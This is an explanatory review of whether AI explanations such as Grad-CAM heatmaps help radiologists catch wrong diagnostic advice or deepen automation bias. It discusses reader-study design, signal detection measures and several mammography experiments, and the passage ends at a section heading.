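# Do explanations help experts catch errors in image-based AI, or deepen automation bias?

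## Image-reading AI, its explanations, and how reader studies test them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read medical images take in an X-ray, a mammogram, a brain scan or a photograph of a skin lesion and return a diagnosis, or a probability for one. Usually the system advises and a clinician makes the final decision. The neural networks in these systems contain millions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reason for a diagnosis directly from them. Developers therefore often add an explanation, which is anything that appears with the output to show why the system gave it, from a patch of colour on the scan to a paragraph of text.

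Explanations matter most when the AI is wrong. Suppose a system reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray and marks the lower left lung with a red patch, but the lung is clear. The patch might lead the radiologist to look there and see that nothing is wrong, or it might make the false diagnosis more convincing. Which happens more often matters for safety. As Berger, Analytis and colleagues note in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes systems, and a person who cannot spot bad outputs provides little oversight. Researchers test the effect of explanations with reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions and the researchers score their answers against a reference standard such as a biopsy result.

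### What the clinician sees

The most common explanation is the heatmap, or saliency map, a colour overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the model's output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. In 37 of them, the explanations scored the importance of image regions or other inputs, and most of those were some form of heatmap. A simpler type of explanation is the marked region, a box or outline around the suspicious finding with no shading inside.

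Other displays compare the patient's image with other images. These may be a similar earlier case with a known diagnosis, typical examples of each diagnosis the system can give, or a counterfactual, which is the patient's own image altered just enough to change the output. Eleven of the 51 studies used such examples. Six used concepts, which are named features that clinicians already look for, such as an irregular pigment network in a mole. Some networks predict the concepts first and derive the diagnosis from them. Others predict the diagnosis directly, and the developers work out afterwards which concepts influenced it.

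Another form of explanation is the written rationale, a few sentences explaining the AI's answer. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, can produce rationales without extra components. A rationale doesn't have to argue for the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on fact-checking, compared texts that justified the AI's verdict with texts that explained why the AI was more or less certain of it.

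Most of these are local explanations, which give reasons for one output about one image. A global explanation describes how the model decides in general, and a display of typical examples for each diagnosis comes close to one.

An explanation can be incorrect or unfaithful, and people often confuse the two. Explanation correctness is the extent to which the explanation's clinical content is true. For example, a report of fluid at the base of the left lung is correct if the fluid is there. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the output. A rationale could describe the scan perfectly but have nothing to do with the computation behind the diagnosis. An explanation could also be faithful but clinically absurd, as when a heatmap highlights a hospital's label in the corner of the film because the network used that label. An explanation with either flaw can accompany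 a right or wrong diagnosis.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM was the most common method in the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, with twenty using it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) to produce heatmaps from existing image networks without retraining them.

It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layer after layer of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records where in the image its pattern appears. Grad-CAM starts from those grids. Choose a diagnosis *c*, say pneumonia, and take the network's raw score for it, *y<sup>c</sup>*. For every cell (*i*, *j*) of every feature map *A<sup>k</sup>*, compute the gradient, which is how fast the pneumonia score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging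 those gradients over all *Z* cells of a map gives one weight for the whole map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The weight is large when the pattern pushes the network towards pneumonia and negative when it pushes away. Next, multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps together, and replace every negative total with zero (the function ReLU does this last part):

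$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In a hypothetical network with only two feature maps, weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with values of 4 and 5 in those maps gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. If the values are 1 and 5, the result is −0.5, which is set to zero, so the cell gets no colour. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

The way the map is computed limits what a clinician can learn from it. The map shows where the network found support for its answer, but not why. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM easily locates a cat in a photograph, but the blurry patch does not show why the network answered "tiger cat" and not some other cat. Similarly, a red patch over a lung would look the same to a radiologist whether the network had responded to fluid, a rib or a smudge. The grid is also coarse, at 14 by 14 cells in the networks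 of the original paper. Stretched over a radiograph 2,100 pixels wide, each cell is 150 pixels wide and covers a large area of lung. The ReLU step also removes evidence against the diagnosis, which may be the evidence a doubtful reader wants.

The method also draws a heatmap for any diagnosis the user picks, right or wrong. The heatmap for a wrong diagnosis may highlight a real lesion that the network has misclassified.

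Readers also cannot tell by eye whether the map is faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, says a faithful map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. It cites earlier checks in which some saliency methods produced much the same map even after researchers scrambled the model's parameters. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether heatmaps overlapped the finding better than shifted or random boxes did, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the output. Networks trained as chest X-ray classifiers passed all three tests, but every medical vision-language model in the audit failed at least one.

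Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on people and found that untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave identical answers. Those users were judging which model was better. A clinician with one patient and one model needs to know whether a particular answer is wrong, and someone could be good at the first task but bad at the second.

### Automation bias and the words for reliance

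The worry that people follow machines into error is older than medical AI and comes from aviation. By 1996, in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues were writing about "automation bias" among crews whose flight computers flew the aircraft, diagnosed malfunctions and recommended what to do. In a later study with airline-type cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described it as a mental shortcut in which people rely on the machine's cues instead of checking carefully themselves, and measured it by two kinds of error. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong directive without checking it, or despite other evidence. In radiology, an omission error would be missing a cancer because the system marked nothing, and a commission error would be calling a harmless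 shadow cancer because the system did.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, tested 80 undergraduates on a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong directive on 6 others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. They also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. Yet the aided group scored better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right so often. The participants were students doing a simple monitoring task, not radiologists. Still, medical studies are worth checking for the same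 pattern of better overall scores but worse performance when the aid is wrong, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice and neglect evidence against it. Sánchez (2026) traces the idea from aviation to clinical decision support in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Researchers now mostly measure automation bias through reliance, meaning what people do with the advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

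Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) argues that such measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. For example, the students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they followed its advice in most of the cases where it was wrong. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the chance that the advice is right. To help catch errors, it has to vary from case to case, because a clinician who correctly believes that a system is right 90% of the time cannot tell from that belief alone which 10% of cases to doubt.

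### What a reader study can isolate

Some reader studies were designed in a way that could not show whether explanations help or harm. At a minimum, a study needs a group of readers who get the AI's advice without an explanation. If it only compares readers working alone with readers who get both advice and a heatmap, the advice could account for any change. By the classification Ud Din and colleagues used, 20 of their 51 studies had no formal comparison condition; clinicians looked at explanations and rated them. A control group can also account for the effect of simply having text to read. Warren and colleagues gave their no-explanation group a passage that only restated the AI's verdict and its certainty.

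Researchers must also decide whether to use a real model or invent the advice. Inventing it lets them choose which cases go wrong, and how. In a mammography experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues told radiologists that the suggestions came from a new AI product, when no such system existed. Sánchez objects that such a study measures the response to purported AI advice, not to any deployed tool. Real models also seem to fail on cases that people find hard. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where an AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it. A second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, agreed with the AI about half the time. An experimenter who plants errors in easy images may therefore overstate how well readers catch them. Made-up explanations that are tidier than anything a real model would produce may have the same effect.

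The order in which clinicians see the conditions can affect a study's results. In a melanoma experiment by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues, 116 clinicians diagnosed the same lesions alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and an explanation, always in that order. By the last pass, they had seen each lesion twice, so the effect of the explanation was mixed with the effects of practice, memory and fatigue, and no statistical method can fully separate them. Researchers avoid this by randomising the order, leaving weeks between sessions, or giving each condition to a different group, though separate groups need many more clinicians, who are expensive. Of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians.

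A related choice is whether readers commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, nearly all from outside medicine, 20 had participants answer first. This lets researchers see who changed their mind, and in which direction. Without the first answer, they can't tell whether a reader who agrees with the AI followed its advice or would have given the same answer anyway. But committing first may itself make people more careful. Designers use it as one way to reduce over-reliance, so it may reduce the over-reliance that a study is trying to measure.

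If a system errs on 5% of cases, a set of 40 images contains about two errors, too few to learn anything from, so researchers raise the error rate. In the Dratsch experiment the advice was wrong on 12 of the 40 test cases, which Sánchez says far exceeds the rate of systems in clinical use. Raising the rate is reasonable if researchers score the cases with right and wrong advice separately. If they report only overall accuracy, the result depends on the share of cases they chose to give wrong advice on. Only six of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues found explicitly tested safety this way, with separate scores.

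Pooling readers can mislead in the same way as pooling cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a finding about older computer-aided detection, which put prompts on mammograms. The prompts raised sensitivity, the share of cancers found, by 0.016 among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 0.145 among the six most discriminating, but an average over all readers would have hidden both effects.

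### Better judgement or more agreement

Once the two kinds of case have separate scores, signal detection theory offers a way to combine them. It grew out of research on how people pick a signal out of noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people overseeing AI. Berger and colleagues use it for advice. Accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Discrimination, written d′, is then

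$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reader who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether she accepts all of it or hardly any. A separate quantity, the response bias *c*, captures her general willingness to accept, and goes down as she becomes more willing:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\,]$$

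In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, readers choose between two diagnoses, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. Without explanations, they accept 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. The table compares two possible effects of explanations.

| Hypothetical condition | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | d′ | *c* | Accuracy if AI errs on 10% | Accuracy if AI errs on 50% |
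|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 | 78% | 70% |
| Explanations that raise acceptance generally | 88% | 53% | 1.10 | −0.63 | 84% | 67.5% |
| Explanations that expose errors | 88% | 30% | 1.70 | −0.33 | 86% | 79% |

In the middle row, readers agree with the AI more often, whether its advice is good or bad, and d′ is unchanged. With an AI that errs on 10% of cases, this still makes them six points more accurate, so a paper could truthfully report that explanations improved diagnosis. Simply asking readers to trust the system might have had the same effect. Only in the bottom row do the explanations help readers tell good outputs from bad ones.

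Real data show a pattern close to the middle row. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw feature-based explanations. They also kept their own right answers against wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. Because the two comparisons have different baselines, they can't be combined into a clean d′. Berger and colleagues did compute d′ for 16 conditions in which AI advice came with an explanation, and found no clear overall change, although only one of the 16 involved clinicians. Even a score labelled "appropriate reliance" can rise without people getting measurably better at telling right advice from wrong, as it did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026).

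d′ has its own weaknesses. A reader who never glanced at the advice and diagnosed 80% of cases correctly would "accept" 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong, for a d′ of 1.68, all of it her own skill. For this reason Berger and colleagues count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. And with few wrong-advice cases per reader, rates of exactly 0% or 100% are common, for which *z* is infinite. The usual repair, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes, is to add half a case to each count and one to each total. A reader who accepts none of four wrong suggestions then scores 0.5/5, or 10%. It works, but estimates from so few cases remain rough.

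### When the trade is worth it

Should a hospital mind if explanations only make its clinicians more agreeable? It depends how often the AI is wrong. Say explanations add *g* percentage points to readers' accuracy when the AI is right and cost *h* points when it is wrong, and that the AI errs on a share *e* of cases. The net change in accuracy is (1 − *e*)*g* − *eh*, which is positive only while

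$$e < \frac{g}{g+h}$$

In the middle row of the table, *g* is 8 and *h* is 13, so the explanations raise overall accuracy until the error rate reaches the break-even point of 8/21, or 38%, and lower it beyond that. In the bottom row, readers gain on both kinds of case, so the explanations raise overall accuracy at any error rate.

The same sum applies to any change with a gain on one side and a loss on the other. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge independently and a second person breaks ties. The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. That puts break-even at about 47%, and the AIs in their data erred on 23% of cases, so the procedure came out ahead. (This compares two workflows and has no bearing on explanations.)

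Few hospitals would buy an AI bad enough to reach the 38% break-even point, but that margin is reassuring only if all mistakes count equally. If the AI errs on 10% of cases, a clinician who accepted everything would be 90% accurate, better than any row of the table. Measured by accuracy alone, clinicians do better by deferring whenever the AI is the better diagnostician. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a critique of AI explanations, calls it arguably naive to think a person provides meaningful oversight when explanations merely induce blind trust, and that remains true even when blind trust raises average accuracy.

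The condition changes when some mistakes do more harm than others. If a mistake on a wrong-advice case does *k* times the harm of a mistake on a right-advice case, it becomes *e* < *g*/(*g* + *kh*). With *k* at 5, break-even in the example falls from 38% to 11%, and with *k* at 10 it falls below 6%, which a respectable system might fail to meet. Signal detection theory has a matching rule for how willing a reader should be to accept advice, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) builds it from the payoff of each possible outcome. With an AI that errs on 10% of cases and equal harm from both kinds of mistake, a reader whose d′ is 1.10 does best by accepting nearly everything, including about 93% of the wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice does nine times as much harm as rejecting right advice, she does best with a neutral criterion, accepting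 about 71% of the right advice and 29% of the wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes.

In medicine, the harm from an error depends more on the diagnosis than on whether the reader accepted or rejected the AI's advice. A reader who accepts a wrong "benign" misses a cancer, and so does one who rejects a right "malignant". Accepting a wrong "malignant" leads to a needless biopsy. To apply the break-even rule properly, a hospital would need separate values of *g* and *h* for each diagnosis the system can give, and estimating them requires more wrong-advice cases than most reader studies contain.

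## Mammograms: wrong AI advice with and without heatmaps

Radiologists already grade mammograms on a short numbered scale called BI-RADS (the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), so it is fairly easy to test how wrong AI advice affects them. The AI suggests a grade, the radiologist gives one, and the researchers compare both with the right answer. Category 1 is a normal mammogram and category 2 a harmless finding, and in both cases the woman goes back to routine screening. Category 3 is probably benign and usually leads to another scan in about six months. Category 4 is suspicious and category 5 highly suggestive of cancer, and both normally lead to a biopsy. Category 0 is for mammograms that need more images before anyone can grade them, and category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed.

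A difference of one category on this scale can change a patient's care. If a radiologist puts a cancer in category 3 when it belongs in category 4, the woman may wait six months for her diagnosis.

### How far wrong advice pulls radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a fictitious AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had some reason to trust the system before it made a mistake. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

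| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded two or three of the twelve mammograms correctly, and the very experienced ones graded five or six correctly. All three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right.

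The gaps in the table overstate the harm from wrong advice because they also include the benefit of right advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how accurately the radiologists would have graded them alone. If they would have got 60% right, then right advice raised their accuracy by about 20 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 15 to 40 points, depending on experience. Sánchez concludes from this and similar work that the evidence doesn't establish how large or how lasting the harm is.

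Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham did measure unaided performance in *Automation bias in action* (2026). They recruited ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. These readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, assessed the same 60 with a commercial AI from Lunit, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. Its errors were genuine, and the team chose the cases to include many of them. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14. It was right about the other 32, of which 26 were cancers.

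The readers were experienced screeners. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) when they read alone to 39% (five or six) when they had the AI.

When the AI raised false alarms, by contrast, median specificity, the share of healthy women whom a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% to 39% on those 14 cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, describes one normal mammogram on which the AI made three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it when reading alone, but only two did with the AI's marks.

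Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes the improvement in readers' accuracy after false alarms as a sign that radiologists' scepticism towards AI marks is reasonably well calibrated. But the readers flagged fewer women both with and without cancer. If they had become less willing in general to call women back for more tests, that could account for most of both changes, with no improvement in judgement. The scores might have contributed, since a reader who was already unsure could take "35 out of 100" as reassurance.

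Experience may also protect readers against false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which were on harmless anatomy. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the false marks, but only 7 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The Nottingham readers were also experienced, yet they still missed cancers when the AI marked nothing.

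The eye-tracking data partly explain how this happened. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers' eyes paused less often, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 when reading alone. On false alarms, the average length of a fixation fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports this second result for the missed cancers, but the team's abstract gives it for the false alarms, as does a passage that Hall quotes from the full paper, which describes "a quicker, more superficial review of FP prompts" (FP means false positive).

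Both changes are tiny. A 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found without AI, unless most of the lost fixations would have fallen on the cancers. Readers may instead have seen the lesions, noticed that the AI hadn't marked them, and decided they were nothing. The reported averages don't show whether readers failed to see the cancers or saw them and dismissed them.

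AI can still improve screening overall. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The Nottingham result is compatible with this. If an AI misses one cancer in ten and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those cancers, they need to gain only 3.6 points on the other nine to keep overall sensitivity the same, although the women whose cancers the AI misses are still worse off.

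### Missed cancers come without an explanation

A heatmap or marked region usually explains something the AI has found. When the AI finds nothing, the radiologist sees an unmarked mammogram and has no explanation to check. The Nottingham readers did worst on these cases, and better explanations of the AI's marks would not have helped them.

Developers could still use Grad-CAM to draw a heatmap for cancer. But if the network missed the cancer, it probably detected little evidence of it at that spot, so the lesion would have a faint colour or none. A radiologist reassured by the lack of a mark could also be reassured by the lack of colour.

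Sometimes there is a mark, but in the wrong place. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* includes 18 cancers that came to light after a negative screening mammogram, in women who had previously had breast surgery or had biopsy clips in place. A commercial AI gave eight of these mammograms a low risk score. It gave the other ten an intermediate or elevated score, but it marked the eventual cancer in only three of them and a different part of the breast in seven. In those seven cases, even a sensible explanation of the mark would have drawn attention to the wrong spot. (Doctors found nine of the 18 cancers by MRI, so some may have been invisible on the mammogram.)

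The AI and the radiologist also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI read each mammogram first and a radiologist read it second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. Some overlap is expected because faint cancers are hard for anyone to see. In the other 13 cases, the AI had correctly drawn a box around the cancer, but the radiologist dismissed it. An explanation might have helped radiologists catch some of those 13, but in the 32 cases the AI had put no mark on the cancer to explain.

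This problem predates neural networks. Radiologists who used older computer-aided detection were more likely to miss abnormalities that the software had also missed, according to research cited in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023). *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the paper interprets as a more efficient search. The same shift of attention may partly explain why radiologists miss what the software misses, since they could overlook a cancer in the areas they spend less time on.

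Lowering the AI's threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked. The Nottingham team recommends that vendors prioritize avoiding misses, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But readers take longer when there are more marks. In the team's study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for a mammogram with no marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more.

A clean mammogram could usefully come with an estimate of how reliable the AI's reading is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* (Hall, 2026) reports on such a system, with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that 94.6% of its negative results were correct. These figures don't show whether radiologists search a clean mammogram harder when the system reports low reliability.

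### An experiment in which heatmaps halved the errors

Heatmaps have a better chance of helping when the AI has found something but graded it wrongly. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience. Each radiologist read the same 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with a grade suggested by an AI, and finally with the suggested grade and a Grad-CAM heatmap.

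In 30% of cases, the researchers moved the AI's suggestion one category up or down without telling the radiologists. This produced 60 altered cases, which were read 360 times in each of the two AI sessions. The researchers used these readings to measure two biases, with 180 readings for each. AuntMinnieEurope's account of the study, *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, gives the counts.

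In the automation bias test, the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before grading the mammogram. They followed the wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. In the anchoring test, they graded the mammogram first and then saw the suggestion. They changed a correct grade to match the wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%) without heatmaps and 31 of 180 (17.2%) with them. Grading first therefore gave them hardly any protection.

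"Anchoring" is a slightly confusing name for the second measure. Psychologists normally use the term for people's tendency to stay too close to the first number they encounter. Here the first number was the radiologist's own grade, so a strongly anchored radiologist would have kept it and ignored the AI. The team measured the opposite, radiologists giving up a correct first judgement to follow wrong advice.

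In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with an AI's estimate. The analysis treated each final answer as a weighted average of the expert's own estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate clearly influenced the experts' answers, and its influence grew under time pressure. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 7% of consultations. This rate isn't comparable to the 34% in the mammogram study, which counts only cases in which researchers had planted an error.

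AI advice can also change a reader's mind by prompting a second look at the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents who changed a grade after seeing AI output said that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. A roughly similar number said that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Among residents who changed only how confident they were, trust in the AI was the main reason. A heatmap could plausibly help readers who go back to the image more than those who simply trust the AI.

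### Can the heatmaps take the credit?

The halving is striking, and it is the kind of result designers of explanations would hope for. But the heatmap session always came last, as it did in the melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues. By then, the radiologists had worked through 200 cases with an AI whose advice the researchers had altered almost a third of the time. A month's break makes particular mammograms harder to remember, but the radiologists would still remember that the AI seemed unreliable. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from growing distrust, and a fourth session without heatmaps might have shown part of the same fall.

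Distrust alone should also have led the radiologists to reject good advice. But on the unaltered cases, their accuracy was 86.2% when they read alone and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, so they evidently hadn't stopped using the AI. The AI's grade alone could have produced that gain, however. To show that heatmaps helped radiologists tell right advice from wrong, the team would need to compare how often they accepted right advice with and without heatmaps.

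The study also had only six readers. Each radiologist supplied 60 of the 360 altered readings per session, so one person who became more careful over the months could shift the result noticeably. Each experience group had only two radiologists. Automation bias in the least experienced pair fell from 41.7% to 20.0%, or from 25 to 12 readings out of 60, but two people are too few to support a conclusion about junior radiologists. Even in the most experienced pair, about one altered case in six still led to a biased decision with heatmaps.

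The statistics raise a separate puzzle. The odds of following wrong advice are the number of times readers followed it divided by the number of times they didn't. Dividing the odds with heatmaps by the odds without them gives the raw odds ratio:

$$\frac{32/148}{65/115} \approx 0.38$$

AuntMinnieEurope reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 for automation bias (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). For anchoring, the raw odds ratio is about 0.41 and the adjusted one is 0.61. The benefit is smaller after adjustment in both cases. From a starting rate of 36.1%, an odds ratio of 0.56 would reduce automation bias to about 24%, a fall of a third instead of a half.

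It's hard to see why statistical adjustment changed the odds ratio here. The same six radiologists read the same cases in both sessions, so differences between radiologists or between cases can't have favoured one session. Allowing for such differences in this type of model usually moves the ratio further from 1, but here it moved closer. The interval is also surprisingly narrow. Calculating it from the counts, treating the readings as independent, gives about 0.23 to 0.62, which is roughly twice as wide on the logarithmic scale statisticians use for odds ratios. Perhaps the model included readings other than the altered ones. Either way, the size of the effect is less certain than "halved" suggests, although the adjusted and unadjusted ratios both favour the heatmaps.

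The most serious problem is that the heatmaps may still have reflected the model's original answers. The researchers altered the suggested grades, but AuntMinnieEurope doesn't specify whether they altered the heatmaps to match. They probably didn't, because Grad-CAM calculates its map from the network's own scores, and a grade changed by hand afterwards has no gradients from which to calculate a new map.

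If the network correctly grades a jagged mass as suspicious, in category 4, and the researchers change the displayed grade to 3, the heatmap still shows a bright patch on the mass. The radiologist sees a reassuring grade next to a worrying picture, and the mismatch is a good clue that something is wrong. When a network makes its own mistake, the wrong grade and the heatmap come from the same computation. The heatmap then shows whatever led the network to the wrong answer, so there may be no mismatch to notice.

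How much the maps revealed depends on how the team coloured them. Many programs scale the colours so that the strongest region in every image is red, however weak the evidence there. Such a map shows location but indicates little about severity, so it would be a poor clue to a one-category change. Still, if the maps did come from the unaltered model, the experiment tested whether radiologists can use a second, more accurate signal to catch a planted error, which is easier than using a wrong model's explanation to discover that the model is wrong.

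### An experiment in which heatmaps made no clear difference

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues avoided the problem of order by giving each condition to a different group. They recruited 92 radiologists, about two-thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe, to read 15 mammograms online. The radiologists graded each breast using categories 1 to 5 and could click a button to see what they believed was a real AI's suggestion. The researchers had made eight of the 30 suggestions wrong, four too high and four too low. Six of these were off by one category, and the other two were off by two categories.

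In the first of two studies, one group got only the AI's suggested grade and another could also open a heatmap. A third group could open the heatmap and a bar chart of features, such as the shape and margin of a mass, that had supposedly influenced the AI. In the second study, all the radiologists had both explanations, but most first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both.

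Across the two studies, the radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos significantly affected their errors. The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, and kept them open for 13% of the reading time on average. They looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

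The radiologists were also bad at telling right advice from wrong. They matched the AI on 79% of its correct grades. Their grades were too low 73% of the time when the AI's was too low, and too high 58% of the time when the AI's was too high. Treating these as acceptance rates gives a *d′* of only about 0.4, and some of that must reflect the radiologists' own reading of the image. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. Overall they got 64% of grades right, while someone who copied every suggestion would have got 73%.

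The finding of no difference between the groups may depend on a flawed measure. The paper's table of errors gives a mean error of about 0.05 of a category, even though 36% of all grades were wrong by at least one category. The mean can only be that small if grades that were too high cancelled out grades that were too low. The researchers had also balanced the AI's wrong suggestions, four too high and four too low, so a group that followed them all could have about the same mean error as a group that rejected them all. If the team compared the explanation groups on this measure, it could have missed a real benefit or harm.

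Other results in the paper make a large benefit from heatmaps less likely. Radiologists who gave too low a grade had most often opened an AI suggestion that was itself too low, and this happened at fairly similar rates in all the groups. If heatmaps had halved these errors, the groups that had them should have stood out. But a moderate effect would be easy to miss, because the 92 participants were split into seven groups of only about 13, and each person saw eight wrong suggestions.

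### Why the results might differ

The two experiments used heatmaps with different origins. In the 92-reader study, a senior radiologist drew them by hand, colouring the area most likely to look pathological. Such a map could help a reader find a lesion, but most of the wrong suggestions were one category off, and a red patch on a mass doesn't show whether it belongs in category 3 or 4. In the six-reader study, the heatmaps probably contained information from a model that had graded the case differently from the number on the screen. If so, heatmaps helped mainly when they contained evidence against the advice.

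Readers may also have used the heatmaps differently in the two studies. In the 92-reader study, radiologists opened the heatmap before the AI's suggestion in 52% of tasks, and in those cases they seem to have used it to decide where to look. In the six-reader study, the heatmap appeared alongside the recommendation, which made the two easier to compare.

A difference in skill is a weaker explanation. More than half of the 92 radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used AI or computer-aided detection. They also worked on their own screens, which could hide fine detail. But among the six readers, the least experienced seemed to gain most from heatmaps. If inexperience makes heatmaps more useful, the larger group should have benefited at least as much.

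The remaining possible explanation is the order of the sessions. The 92 radiologists used the AI once, on 15 mammograms, and had little chance to discover its faults. The six had used it for a whole session before they saw a heatmap. To separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the heatmap, researchers would need to randomise the session order, choose cases that the model itself gets wrong, and show each with the heatmap the model actually produces.

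## Heatmaps that changed little: a biased hospital model, brain scans and an emergency department

A test of heatmaps is fairer when they come from the same faulty model as the wrong advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test in JAMA in 2023. They trained models to be wrong for a known reason, generated heatmaps from those models, and randomly chose which clinicians would see the heatmaps. The trial had 457 participants, nearly four times as many as the largest study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed.

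### A model with a built-in bias

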